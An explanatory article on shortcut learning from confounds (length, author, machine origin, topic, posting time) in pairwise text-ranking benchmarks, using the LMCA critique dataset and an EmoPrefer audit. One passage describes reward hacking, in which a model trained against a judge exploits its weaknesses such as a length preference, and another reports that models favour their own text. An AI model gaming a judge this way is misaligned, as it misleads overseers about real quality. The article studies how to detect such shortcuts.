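# Shortcut learning from confounds in pairwise text-ranking benchmarks

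## What a pairwise ranking score measures and what a shortcut is

A pairwise text-ranking benchmark is a test set of text pairs, each labeled to show which text people judged better. A model, called the judge, picks one text from each pair, and its score is the share of picks that match the labels. Researchers build such benchmarks for qualities that people find easier to compare than to measure, such as the strength of an argument. But a judge can match the labels without judging quality. If the better texts also tend to be longer, or to come from one author, a judge that picks by length or authorship will match most of the labels.

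*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld et al., 2025) contains short position texts, critiques of them, and experts' ratings of the critiques. One position claims to derive an "ought" from an "is". It argues that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and that Bertie therefore morally ought to marry Madeline. Both premises look descriptive, but the conclusion is a moral obligation.

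Two critiques of this position open with the same sentence, which grants that the argument is valid but denies that it gets from "is" to "ought". Critique 1 then wrongly objects that the first premise already contains an "ought", when the premise only states what Aunt Dahlia believes. Critique 3 objects to the second premise, because calling all her beliefs true amounts to claiming, among other things, that we ought to do whatever she thinks we ought to do. On a scale from 0 to 1, three raters gave Critique 1 overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, and Critique 3 scores of 0.95, 1 and 1. The benchmark item consists of the position, the two critiques and the label "Critique 3 is better".

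Critique 3 is also about three times as long as Critique 1. A judge that always picks the longer text gets this item right.

### From ratings to a score

Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs on which the judge picks the text that people preferred. Cooper and colleagues instead measure disagreement, with the pairwise ranking error rate. A pair scores 0 if the judge's ratings put the two texts in the same order as the expert's, 1 if they put them in the opposite order, and ½ if the judge rates both texts the same. They average these scores over the pairs within each position and then over positions, so every position counts equally, however many pairs it has. Random guessing gives an error of 0.5 on average.

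A pairwise ranking score depends only on which of two texts the judge rates higher. Claude Opus 4, prompted to rate Critique 1, gave it 0.9 overall, one of its largest mistakes on the dataset. If it had given Critique 3 a 0.95, the pair would still count as correct. A ranking score ignores how far off each rating is, but it also gives no credit for knowing the dataset's average rating. Measures such as mean squared error do reward a judge for guessing the average, and only a few frontier models had a better mean squared error than a constant guess of the average.

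The plain error rate treats a near-tie and a blunder alike. The weighted pairwise ranking error charges each mistake the gap between the two human ratings. Write $h_A > h_B$ for the human ratings of texts A and B. The cost of the pair is

- $0$ if the judge rates A above B,
- $(h_A - h_B)/2$ if the judge rates them equal,
- $h_A - h_B$ if the judge rates B above A.

Take human ratings of 0.45 and 0.43. Preferring the wrong text costs 0.02, a tie costs 0.01, and the right order costs nothing. On the Aunt Dahlia pair, with ratings of 1 and 0, the same three outcomes cost 1, 0.5 and 0, so one mistake there weighs as much as fifty on the close pair. The reasoning is that a mistake on a close pair matters less and may not be a mistake at all, given how noisy human ratings are. (Anyone implementing the measure should note that the paper's printed formula for ties uses the judge's own ratings, which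 would make every tie free. Its worked example shows that the human gap is meant.)

The chance level of the weighted error depends on how far apart the paired texts are, because a random guess has an expected error of half the gap between them. In the 2025 results, random ratings scored 0.173 and GPT-5, the best model, scored 0.080. An error of 0.080 would be unimpressive on a dataset where random guessing scored 0.10.

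The dataset has since grown to 560 positions and 1,461 critiques, and its main public score is no longer pairwise. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI benchmarks, describes the score as the correlation between a model's ratings and the experts' ratings, multiplied by 100. A cue that predicts the experts' ratings can raise this score too.

### Turning comparisons into scores, and scores into training

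Often nobody has rated the texts on a scale, and all there is to work with is a list of comparisons. The usual way to turn comparisons into scores is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each text $i$ a hidden score $z_i$ and sets the probability that $i$ beats $j$ to

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{z_i}}{e^{z_i}+e^{z_j}} = \sigma(z_i - z_j), \qquad \sigma(d)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73, and a lead of 2 gives 0.88. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the probabilities, because they depend only on score differences. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (Licht, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) fits this model to human comparisons of political texts, such as which of two campaign advertisements attacks an opponent more.

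The same formula supplies the loss for fine-tuning a judge, that is, for continuing to train an existing language model on the labelled pairs. Replace the hidden score with $r_\theta(x)$, the number that a model with parameters $\theta$ outputs for text $x$, and minimise

$$\ell = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x_h) - r_\theta(x_l)\big),$$

where $x_h$ is the text that people preferred and $x_l$ the other one. Equal scores cost 0.69. A lead of 2 for the right text costs 0.13, and a lead of 2 for the wrong text costs 2.13. Training adjusts the parameters to shrink the average cost.

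This loss doesn't depend on why the preferred text gets the higher score. For example, a judge that can detect only whether a text is by author A can still reduce its loss. If every pair contains exactly one text by A, and that text wins 80% of the time, the judge minimizes its loss by adding a constant $\beta$ to the scores of A's texts such that $\sigma(\beta)=0.8$, which gives $\beta = \ln 4 \approx 1.39$. Its average loss falls from 0.69 to 0.50 and its accuracy rises to 80%, even though it has learned nothing about arguments.

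### Confounds and shortcuts

Authorship in that example is a confound, which is a property of the texts that is statistically associated with the label but is not the quality the benchmark is meant to measure. A judge that follows the rule "pick the text by A" is using a shortcut, which is a decision rule that relies on a confound in place of the intended quality. A judge may ignore even a strong confound in a dataset, so finding one shows only that a high score could come from a shortcut. Showing that it does requires further evidence.

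Statisticians often use "confounder" more narrowly, to mean a common cause. *A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning* (Cho, 2024) gives verbosity as an example. Style affects both how an answer reads and how the rater judges it, since the rater may half-consciously mistake a long answer for a good one. This makes the label partly wrong, but a confound can also arise when the labels are sound. If an expert writes long critiques and most of them are strong, length becomes associated with quality even though no rater was misled. Cooper and colleagues report this pattern in their data, where model-written critiques are disproportionately weak, and they suspect that a judge could score well on the data "in meaningless ways".

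Weighting pairs by the gap in human ratings can make a coarse cue look better than it does on plain accuracy. In an invented example, a position has two critiques by a language model, rated 0 and 0.05, and two by a person, rated 0.9 and 1. A judge that always ranks the person's critiques above the model's, and ties critiques by the same kind of author, orders the four mixed pairs correctly and ties on the other two. Its accuracy is 83%, with ties at half credit. Its weighted error is 0.0125, which is 96% below the 0.32 expected from a coin flip, although it cannot tell the better from the worse critique by the same kind of author. The weighting is still a reasonable way to handle noisy ratings, but a low weighted error is weak evidence of fine discrimination wherever source and quality are correlated.

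### Why a random split does not reveal a shortcut

The standard safeguard in machine learning is a held-out test set, made by shuffling the examples, training on most of them and testing on the rest. This catches a model that has memorised its training data. As Cho explains, it estimates performance on new examples from the same distribution as the training examples. Shuffling makes the training and test sets alike, including in their confounds. If the longer text wins 80% of the training pairs, it will win 80% of the test pairs, give or take sampling error.

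In an invented set of 100 test pairs, human labelers judged the longer text better in 80. The other 20 are conflict pairs, in which they judged the shorter text better.

| | 80 pairs where the longer text is better | 20 conflict pairs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge that reads for quality, with some mistakes | 64 right | 16 right | 80% |
| Judge that picks the longer text | 80 right | 0 right | 80% |

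The two judges have only their score in common. A test set ten times as large would measure the 80% more precisely, but it would not distinguish between them. Repeating the train-test split does not help either. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports that a language model fine-tuned on the rated critiques had a lower weighted error than the untuned model on all five splits. This makes a lucky split an unlikely explanation, but a cue present throughout the dataset would appear in every split. The write-up uses rewritten critiques to investigate that possibility.

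Cho illustrates the problem with photographs from a forest, where a bird usually sits on a branch near the bottom of the frame. A detector can look for the bird or for the branch, and in that forest either works pretty well. Indoors, where birds sit in cages, the branch detector fails. Cho adds that if leaves hide half the bird, the branch is useful evidence, and anyone who only wants good predictions in that forest should use it. Similarly, a ranking judge can reasonably use length to predict labels on texts from the same pool. But a score achieved this way cannot support the claim people usually want to make from it, that the judge can recognise a good argument wherever it comes from.

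Random splits have a second weakness that is easier to fix. Each text usually appears in many pairs, about 20 in the campaign-advertisement data, so splitting the pairs at random puts the same texts in both the training and test sets. Licht and colleagues held out 100 texts and tested on every pair that contained at least one of them. The other text in the pair was usually from the training set, which they note biases the accuracy of their fine-tuned models upward. For their main results, they therefore compared scores on the held-out texts alone. Holding out texts prevents a judge from memorizing them, but it does not remove a confound they share with the training texts.

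### What fine-tuning adds to prompting

A prompted judge gets instructions and perhaps a few examples. It may well have biases, such as a preference for fluent prose, but these come from its earlier training. It has no way to learn that one author wins 80% of the time in this dataset. Fine-tuning supplies hundreds or thousands of labels from which the model can learn this pattern, including whether the cue predicts a win or a loss and how much weight to give it.

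Fine-tuning on labeled pairs can help a small model match or outperform a much larger prompted one. Licht and colleagues compared prompted models of up to 72 billion parameters with much smaller fine-tuned ones. On statements from congressional hearings, where the question was which speaker was grandstanding, the best prompted model's scores had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the human-derived scores. The small model DeBERTa-v3-large reached 0.67 after training on 500 pairs and 0.78 after training on all of them. Some of that gain presumably comes from learning what the annotators meant by grandstanding, as intended, but some could come from regularities peculiar to the dataset. We can't tell from the correlation alone how much comes from each.

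*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found dependence on a cue in a different task, in which judges must name the step where an AI agent's run went wrong. Fine-tuning raised two models to nearly 100% accuracy on held-out tasks. The experimenters then changed where the agent's reasoning stopped in the record, without changing the faulty step, and the fine-tuned judges' accuracy fell by 31 to 99 percentage points. Before fine-tuning, the same change had lowered the larger model's accuracy by only 4.5 points. The near-perfect scores therefore depended heavily on a feature of the records that should have been irrelevant, and testing on held-out tasks did not reveal this.

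Prompting is still not the safer choice in general. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* that practitioners often prefer fine-tuned judges because they perform better at smaller sizes and are more resistant to common biases. But that resistance does not prevent a judge from learning an uncommon bias from its training labels.

### Earlier history

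The problem is older than language-model judges. In natural language inference, a model classifies whether a premise implies a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. In 2018 Adam Poliak and colleagues, and separately Suchin Gururangan and colleagues, trained classifiers that saw only the hypothesis. On several well-known datasets, these classifiers clearly beat always giving the most frequent answer. They could do so because crowd workers had written many of the hypotheses, and their phrasing tended to differ with the correct answer. In 2020 Robert Geirhos and colleagues combined this and similar findings from other fields, including computer vision, into a general account. They used "shortcut" for a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails to transfer to harder or more realistic conditions.

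### Why it matters more where there is no answer key

In mathematics or programming, a suspicious score can be investigated by checking the answers. What Cooper and colleagues call conceptual questions, such as whether a moral theory is right, have no accessible true answer and no agreed method for finding one. They rate arguments because people can often agree that a critique is strong while disagreeing about the conclusion. The human ratings are then the only standard, so a judge that has learned to predict them through a shortcut will look the same as one that has learned to assess arguments.

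Such judges may soon be used to train models as well as rank them. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, argue that much of the work of reducing risks from AI depends on conceptual reasoning, and that models are typically worse at it because training relies on reliable feedback. A trained judge could provide that feedback. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* presents its judge as a step towards a reward model, whose scores are used to train another model. It predicts that reward hacking, in which the second model raises its score by exploiting the judge's weaknesses, will be a major challenge. A shortcut is one such weakness. If the judge favours length, the model in training will write longer texts whether or not the arguments improve. Length then stops predicting quality, and the judge's held-out accuracy doesn't estimate its performance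 on the new texts because it was measured on the old ones.

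## How author, source and style come to predict the label

Fine-tuning teaches a judge to favour longer texts only if longer texts won more often in the training data. A property like length can become associated with winning in three ways. Some authors write better than others, so their habits of style appear more often in winning texts. Raters may recognise an author, or notice that a machine wrote the text, and let that affect their rating. Dataset builders may also have tied source to quality, for example by taking prize-winning essays from one website and ordinary ones from another.

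Blind rating, in which raters aren't told the source of a text, reduces only the bias that comes from recognizing the source, though benchmark builders often treat it as a complete fix. If one author really is better, or if the dataset holds one website's best essays and another's average ones, the source will still predict the labels even when raters are perfectly fair.

### The critiques and ratings in LMCA

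The dataset behind the Aunt Dahlia example is called LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation). It has plausible examples of all three problems, and its makers have described its construction and weaknesses in unusual detail.

For the first version, Cooper and colleagues adapted 168 positions from books and 108 from magazines, blogs and online forums. Another 68 were written mainly by language models, 41 come from volunteers' philosophy coursework, 28 come from other datasets, and 27 are hand-written. The topics include decision theory, ethics, philosophy of mind, politics and AI safety. Language models wrote 478 of the 951 rated critiques of these positions.

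Raters score each critique from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions:

- **Centrality:** how badly the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false.
- **Strength:** how far the critique refutes those claims.
- **Correctness:** what proportion of the critique is true.
- **Clarity:** how well a careful reader can pin down what the critique means.
- **Dead weight:** how much of the text contributes nothing to the argument.
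- **Single issue:** whether the critique sticks to one objection.
- **Overall:** how good the critique is, all things considered.

Raters multiply a critique's centrality by its strength to get a starting overall score. For example, a critique that half refutes a claim that half the position depends on starts at 0.25. Raters then adjust this score for insight, clarity, errors and padding. The pairwise scores use only the overall score.

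Emery Cooper, the primary rater, rated 946 of the 951 critiques. Five other people rated between 25 and 211 each. A short critique of a short position took about 5 to 15 minutes to rate. Some ratings took more than half an hour, according to the announcement of the first release, *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available (AI for AI safety/AI for philosophy)*.

The August 2026 version has 560 positions, 1,461 critiques (now called "arguments") and 2,140 ratings. Cooper and colleagues report that Cooper rated all but 16 of the critiques. The totals imply that at least 782 critiques, more than half, have only one rating, so the labels are largely one careful person's judgment, including any tastes she has in prose.

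### Some authors write better critiques

Cooper and colleagues warn that model-written critiques are weak, while their own team's long critiques have a distinct style and are almost always strong. Because of both patterns, they suspect that a judge could do well "in meaningless ways".

Much of this difference in quality is probably real. A researcher who writes several paragraphs against a position usually has a substantive point to make, and the language models of 2025 often didn't. If so, collecting more ratings would only confirm the labels. But the text also contains the author's spelling, sentence rhythm and favourite examples, and a judge can learn to reward those instead of the argument.

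The rubric also links length to quality. A critique with one correct argument and several wrong ones generally gets the same product of centrality and strength as the correct argument alone, so adding objections rarely lowers the score and may raise it. If each objection has an independent 30% chance of succeeding, a critique with three has a 66% chance of containing at least one that succeeds. Longer critiques are therefore more often good by the rubric's standard, but a judge could predict this by counting words.

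The overall rating offsets some of this advantage, since raters can mark down errors and waffle. In the rubric's example, a perfect refutation might be worth only 0.5 because the text around it is unclear and full of mistakes. Wordiness alone, though, doesn't count as dead weight. The association between length and rating would probably persist even with a single anonymous author and ideal raters.

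### Raters who recognise the source

Raters could see a critique's listed source when they made some of the early ratings for LMCA, until the team hid it as "an obvious confounder". Partway through, the team also began to use tags that could sway a rating, so it had to hide the tags on each item.

Even when the source field is hidden, raters can often infer the source from the prose. Cooper and colleagues say that the rating procedure was blind, but that it is often obvious whether a language model wrote a critique. Four of the paper's five authors are also raters, so some of them have presumably rated critiques written by a close colleague or by themselves, and they would recognize their own writing.

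Recognizing a critique's source can bias its score most when the critique is vague. The raters found it hard to score critiques that hint at an obvious good objection without spelling it out. Text from language models often causes this problem, because it occasionally seems to make a correct point by accident, and the next few sentences then reveal a misunderstanding of it. The rater has to decide whether the critique makes the point, and might naturally give a known philosopher the benefit of the doubt but not a chatbot, even for the same sentence.

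Agreement between raters is weak evidence against this kind of bias. In LMCA's validation set, four to six people independently rated about 50 critiques and then spent seven to eight hours discussing them. The raters' initial scores had a weighted pairwise error between 0.007 and 0.024 against the average of the final ratings, and GPT-5 had an error of 0.068 (with an equally large margin of error). The low human error suggests that the ratings aren't very noisy, but raters would also agree if they all recognized chatbot prose and marked it down.

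A randomised experiment can separate the effect of recognising an author from the effect of the author's ability. *Identity Effects in Social Media* (Sean Taylor, Lev Muchnik and colleagues, 2022) reports one from a social news website, where commenters' names were randomly shown or hidden. When the names were visible, people voted more in line with the commenters' reputations. Randomisation balanced the quality of the comments across the two conditions, so the difference must come from seeing the name. A benchmark that takes its labels from public votes inherits this effect wherever voters can see who posted each text. For expert ratings, the equivalent test would be to show different raters the same critique under different bylines.

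LMCA's quality control also gave language models a small influence on the labels. Cooper rechecked the ratings on which she disagreed most with the strongest model raters. This check was less likely to catch mistakes that she shared with the models. The effect may be minor, because on the validation set the team felt that seeing the models' judgments added little beyond the second look itself. The dataset also keeps the original ratings for comparison.

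### How choosing the texts creates a confound

To select model-written critiques for LMCA, the team generated a large number, had their best model judges rate all of them, and kept critiques on which the judges disagreed. They also added some that the best judges rated highly, including ones that didn't deserve it. Finally, they picked by hand for diversity, suitability and interest. This selection is more useful than a random sample, since most random critiques would be easy to rate and we would learn little about the best models from them. However, it can also create associations that weren't in the unfiltered critiques.

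Suppose a language model writes 100 critiques. Half make a strong argument and half are in polished prose, with 25 critiques in each combination, so polish does not predict strength. A model judge then gives a high rating to any critique that is strong, polished or both, and the benchmark builder keeps only the critiques with high ratings.

| Critiques | Before filtering | Kept for a high rating | Kept for disagreement |
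|---|---|---|---|
| Strong and polished | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| Strong and plain | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Weak and polished | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Weak and plain | 25 | 0 | 0 |

Among the critiques kept because they were rated highly, every plain one is strong, but only half of the polished ones are. The filter also raised the share of strong critiques from 50% to 67%, so the dataset no longer shows how well this source usually writes.

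The last column assumes two judges, one who looks only at the argument and one who looks only at the polish. They disagree exactly when a critique is strong and plain or weak and polished. If the builder keeps only those cases, picking the plainer text gets every pair of a strong and a weak critique right, even if all the human ratings are correct. Blind rating doesn't prevent this, because the builder selects the cases before anyone rates them.

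Real judges match this description less closely, and the effect in LMCA may be small. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes the selection pressure as fairly weak, but it also reports a result that selection would help explain. In one held-out test split, 100 critiques have an expert rating of 0.1 or lower. Language models wrote 58 of them and people wrote 42. Before any fine-tuning, Qwen 3.6-27B gave a score of at least 0.9 to 29% of these model-written critiques and 10% of the human-written ones.

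Qwen may overrate fluent machine prose, or the filter may have let in the kind of weak critique that model judges tend to overrate. The percentages are consistent with either explanation or both. Either way, fine-tuning on such data would reward a judge for giving lower scores to text that sounds machine-written, and this would improve its results on LMCA even if it became no better at assessing arguments.

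The filter also affects comparisons between models. If a builder adds critiques because a particular judge rated them too highly, the test set will contain a disproportionate number of that judge's mistakes. A different model that is equally error-prone overall would get a better score.

### Votes and posting time

Online forums supply far more labels than experts could, because readers have already voted on the texts. But a vote total depends on how many people saw a text as well as on how good it is. A comment posted in the first ten minutes has longer to collect votes than one posted the next day. Early votes can also attract more votes. In *Social Influence Bias* (2013), Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor gave randomly chosen comments on a news site a single upvote as soon as they appeared. Those comments ended up with scores about 25% higher on average than comments left alone.

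Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues built the Stanford Human Preferences dataset from pairs of Reddit comments on the same post. They included a pair only if the comment with the higher score was posted later, so its extra votes can't come from having been up longer.

Although the rule solves one problem, it also makes the preferred comment the later one in every pair, so a predictor given only the timestamps would be right 100% of the time. A judge's input normally has no timestamps, but some comments reveal their place in the order, for example by answering an earlier comment or opening with "as others have said". How much a judge could gain from such traces is an empirical question. The builder can at least prevent the direct leak by keeping timestamps out of the input.

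### Can a model tell who wrote a text?

Most ranking benchmarks don't show the judge an author's name, so a judge can use authorship as a shortcut only if it can recognise the author, or the type of author, from the text itself. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) tested how well current models do this. They gave a model one text and asked who wrote it. The model had no web access, list of candidates or samples of anyone's writing.

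A model might have seen a published text with its author's name during training, so the researchers used 18,677 texts that were either private or newer than the tested models' training data. The largest set contains 15,136 anonymous reviews that 3,342 people wrote for ICML 2020, a machine learning conference. The reviewers' identities had never been public. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55% of these reviews, Claude Opus 5.5 for 49%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash for 5%. Fable 5.2 also named the account behind 31% of 1,258 recent Reddit comments.

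Telling machines from people was easier still. On 36,427 documents, three frontier models were right about who wrote the prose 94–95% of the time. In a separate test on texts by 34 language models, Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models, though for only 20% of those from eight other developers. The models' explanations mention small habits of formatting. GPT models tend to leave out the comma before "and" in a list, Claude models put spaces around dashes, and Gemini models mix curly and straight quotation marks. (A model's account of its own reasons isn't proof of what it relied on, but a builder can easily check for these habits.)

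It is less clear how far the results on individual authors carry over to a dataset like LMCA. Authors are harder to identify from short texts, and many critiques are only a few sentences long. Fable 5.2 named the author of 14% of stories under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000, with about 30 stories in each group. The models also did best with writers who were already familiar to them. Opus 5.5 named the writer of fewer than 2% of texts by people it reported as completely unfamiliar.

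A ranking judge, however, has an easier task than picking one person out of everyone who has written online. It only has to tell a handful of regular contributors apart, or tell all of them from a language model, and it never has to name anyone. Fine-tuning also supplies examples of each contributor's writing, labelled with wins and losses. Desai and colleagues cite earlier studies in which classifiers trained on texts from a fixed set of language models learned to distinguish the models' texts. Short length may also be less of an obstacle to separating people from machines, the split that matters most in LMCA. In the company test, both Claude models were right on all 29 texts under 500 words from the three big developers.

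### Style or subject matter

A model could name an author just by knowing who works on a subject. To estimate how much this contributes, Desai and colleagues used 34 recent papers on language processing that an AI-text detector had classed as human-written. They gave Opus 5.5 either five keywords or the title and abstract, and asked it to name two researchers who work on the problem, one senior and one early in their career. They told it that they were not asking who wrote the paper. An answer counted as correct if either researcher was an author of the paper. In the usual task, the model saw the full main text and had to name an author.

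| What Opus 5.5 saw | Papers with a correct author |
|---|---|
| Five topic keywords | 12% |
| Title and abstract | 53% |
| Full main text | 76% |

The broad topic alone reveals little, but a precise description of the research question reveals a lot. The increase from 53% to 76% represents only eight papers, and it doesn't measure style alone because the full text adds the authors' methods, examples and discussion of earlier work as well as more of their prose, some of which is already in the abstract.

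Paraphrasing gives a more direct comparison, because it changes the wording and is meant to keep the content. The researchers had Gemini 4 Argon rewrite texts to make the author's style harder to identify. On 398 private peer reviews from a smaller group of volunteers, the success rate of Opus 5.5 and Argon fell from about 41% to about 15%. On the papers, Opus 5.5's rate fell only from 35% to 31%. Wording seems to carry much of the signal in reviews, while papers remain recognisable by their content. Paraphrasing the texts in a benchmark to make them anonymous is therefore likely to leave some authorship cues.

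Subject matter alone can also predict the label. Suppose the experts on a team write most of the critiques on decision theory, and language models write most of those on politics. Critiques on decision theory will then have higher ratings on average. Comparing only critiques of the same position removes this advantage, because they share a topic. But LMCA's current main score is a correlation across the whole dataset, so differences between topics can affect it.

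Recognising a text's source sometimes affects how a language model judges it. A 2024 study by Arjun Panickssery and colleagues, cited by Desai and colleagues, found that language models can identify their own text and tend to favour it. This matters most for benchmarks in which a language model supplies the labels, because the labels then partly reflect its bias towards its own text.

### Common confounds

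Several confounds can occur together. In LMCA, for instance, a long critique is more likely to be strong partly because a team member may have written it, so the effects of length and authorship are hard to separate.

| Confound | How it comes to predict the label | Where to expect it | Effect of hiding the source from raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author | Some authors write better; raters or voters favour people they know | Expert-rated sets with few contributors; forums with visible usernames | Reduces favouritism if raters can't recognise the prose; leaves real differences in skill |
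| Human or machine origin | One group writes better on average; raters mark down machine prose; builders filter the two groups differently | Sets that mix human and model-written texts | Partial, because machine prose is often obvious; no effect on filtering |
| Length | Longer texts make more points; raters mistake length for thoroughness | Essays, critiques and chatbot answers | Almost none |
| Formatting | Raters like headings and lists; each model has its own punctuation habits | Comparisons of chatbot answers | Little, because the formatting stays visible |
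| Topic | Strong authors cluster on some subjects; raters prefer some subjects | Sets that compare texts across prompts or forums | Almost none |
| Time of posting | Early posts collect more votes; a rule against this can make the later post always win | Sets with labels from votes or engagement | None |

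## Checks that need only the existing pairs and labels

A builder who suspects one of these confounds can look for its effect before collecting any new texts or ratings. The checks need only the pairs, the labels, a record of who or what wrote each text, and the judges' predictions. In order, they are:

1. Fit a content-blind probe, a simple predictor that sees features such as length and source but never the text's content.
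2. Train a classifier to name a text's source from its words.
3. Compute how often each source wins in the training data, and use that record to predict new pairs.
4. Score every judge on all pairs, on pairs of similar length, and on conflict pairs, where the label goes against the sources' record.
5. Shuffle and swap the source names to see which features the probe depends on.

Cooper and colleagues only suspect that a judge could do well on LMCA without assessing arguments. In *Style over Substance*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested a similar suspicion on the EmoPrefer benchmark and ran all five checks.

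### The EmoPrefer data

Each EmoPrefer item has a short video of a person and two written descriptions of that person's emotional state. Annotators pick the more accurate description or call a tie. The judge gets the video, its sound and both descriptions, and predicts the annotators' choice. The labels are meant to reflect how accurately the descriptions match the video, so a judge that can't see the video should do much worse than one that can.

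There are two public versions. *EmoPrefer* (Lian, Sun and colleagues, 2025) took descriptions from two existing datasets and kept 574 pairs on which three annotators agreed. The second version has 2,096 pairs, each labelled by one annotator. Seven AI systems, called generators, wrote the descriptions in the second version, and the two descriptions in a pair always come from different generators. *MER 2026* (Lian, Jia and colleagues, 2026) offers both versions as training data for a public competition.

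The audit mostly concerns the second version. Yang and colleagues removed 471 ties, which left 1,625 decided pairs. They split the data into five folds, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and repeated this until every pair had been tested once.

### Why weighted F1 is not accuracy

EmoPrefer's main score is a weighted F1, which treats "first description wins" and "second description wins" as two classes. For each class $c$, precision $P_c$ is the share of the judge's picks of $c$ that are right, and recall $R_c$ is the share of pairs labelled $c$ that the judge gets right. The score is

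$$\text{WAF} = 100\sum_c \frac{n_c}{N}\,F1_c, \qquad F1_c = \frac{2P_cR_c}{P_c+R_c},$$

where $n_c$ is the number of pairs labelled $c$ and $N$ is the total.

Weighted F1 penalises a judge for always giving the same answer. In the audited data, one position wins 1,000 pairs and the other 625. A judge that always picks the position that wins more often has an accuracy of 61.5%, but its weighted F1 is only 46.9 because its F1 on the other class is zero. A coin flip has a weighted F1 of about 50.7.

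On the competition's 379 test pairs, two of the official baseline models, Video-LLaVA and LLaMA-VID, both had an accuracy of 53.03% and a weighted F1 of 36.76. A judge that always picked the position that wins 201 of the 379 pairs would get exactly these scores, so both models probably picked the same position every time. Accuracy and weighted F1 are close when a judge makes similar numbers of mistakes in both directions, as with Qwen2.5-Omni, the best baseline, which had an accuracy of 78.89% and a weighted F1 of 78.74.

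### Fit a content-blind probe

Yang and colleagues used a logistic regression probe, which adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability. Its input was 18 numbers per pair, with no video and no text from either description. Four of the numbers describe length: the two character counts, their difference, and the logarithm of their ratio. The other 14 indicate which of the seven generators wrote each description.

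The probe had a weighted F1 of 56.1 with length alone, 65.5 with the generators alone, and 65.8 with both. A 7-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned on the descriptions, without the video, scored 66.5. A fine-tuned model of the same size that also received 12 video frames and the sound scored 66.8. Each of the last three scores has a 95% confidence interval of about ±2.5 points, so the probe with both inputs and the two fine-tuned models are statistically hard to tell apart.

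A score in the mid-60s on these pairs is therefore not evidence that a judge compared the descriptions with the video. If anything, the evaluation favored the judges, because the researchers kept the training checkpoint that scored best on the test fold.

But equal scores do not prove that the judges use the same cue as the probe. Two predictors that are each right on two thirds of the pairs could both be right at once on as few as one third of them. The two fine-tuned judges scored 65.6 and 65.3 on 310 pairs of similar length, yet on 75 of those pairs exactly one of them was right. A builder should compare the predictions pair by pair as well as the overall scores.

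A probe can also score close to chance, which is a better result for the benchmark. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) describes a small network that predicts which of two replies people preferred from a language model's internal states. Picking the longer reply matched the label on 52.9% of the test pairs, and the network did about 12 points better. A simple length rule can't explain that lead, but the network might still use length on some kinds of pair. Testing for this would require an analysis that holds length fixed. An earlier version of the work used only 500 pairs and found that the rejected replies were longer on average. On the full test set, the preferred replies were slightly longer on average, so a probe fitted to a few hundred pairs isn't reliable enough to settle a small effect.

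### Check whether the text reveals its source

The probe reads each generator's name from a record that the judges never see. Its score is relevant to the judges only if they could work out the generator from the description.

Yang and colleagues trained a classifier to identify which of seven generators wrote each description. It used counts of single words and two-word phrases, with less weight on those common across the descriptions. Both descriptions from a pair were kept in the same fold. The classifier identified the right generator for 99.5% of the held-out descriptions, compared with 14.3% for guessing. It had no access to the preference labels, so this result shows only that a judge could infer the source from the text, not that any judge uses it or which words would matter.

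Classifiers can be this accurate on text other than emotion descriptions. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to identify which of five chatbots wrote an answer, and it was right 97.1% of the time. Accuracy barely fell when they shuffled the words in each answer, so much of the signal is in which words a model uses. In a test with four smaller models, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 93.0% when they told the models to stay under 100 words, and to 91.4% when they told them to write plain text without formatting. So even if a benchmark builder generates texts to a strict length and format, a classifier will still be able to identify their source.

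A high score from the source probe is less worrying if a builder's classifier does no better than guessing, although a larger model might use cues that word counts don't capture.

### Compute the source prior

The source prior turns a source's past results into a prediction. For source $g$, it is

$$\pi(g) = \frac{\text{comparisons in the training folds that } g \text{ wins}}{\text{comparisons in the training folds that include } g}.$$

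For a new pair, the rule picks the text whose source has the higher $\pi$. In EmoPrefer, win rates range from 32% to 79%. The generator with the longest descriptions wins only 63% of its comparisons, so length alone doesn't explain the win rates.

The counts must come only from the training folds. If an author appears in just one comparison and wins it, including that comparison in the counts sets $\pi$ to 1, and the rule then "predicts" a result that was used to compute $\pi$. This would hardly matter with seven generators and 1,625 pairs, but in a dataset with hundreds of occasional contributors it could make a prior with no predictive value look highly accurate.

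A source's win rate also depends on its opponents, so a mediocre source that is mostly paired with weak ones will have a high win rate. A Bradley-Terry model with one score per source corrects for this, and the generator-only probe largely does too, because it also takes both sources into account. On EmoPrefer the correction makes little difference, since the probe scored 65.5 and the plain win-rate rule 64.8.

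The rule agreed with the annotator's choice on 1,073 of the 1,625 pairs, or 66%. That figure alone doesn't show whether the annotator preferred some generators' style or those generators were actually more accurate.

### Score the judges on three sets of pairs

The first set contains all the decided pairs. The second contains the length-matched pairs, whose texts differ in length by less than 15% of the longer one. The third contains the conflict pairs, whose labels go against the source prior.

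| Predictor | All 1,625 pairs | 310 length-matched pairs | 552 conflict pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length probe | 56.1 | 40.0 | 18.8 |
| Generator probe | 65.5 | 63.6 | 6.5 |
| Length and generator probe | 65.8 | 64.4 | 9.8 |
| Source prior | 64.8 | 64.4 | 0 |
| Fine-tuned, text only | 66.5 | 65.6 | 20.4 |
| Fine-tuned, 12 frames and sound | 66.8 | 65.3 | 27.5 |
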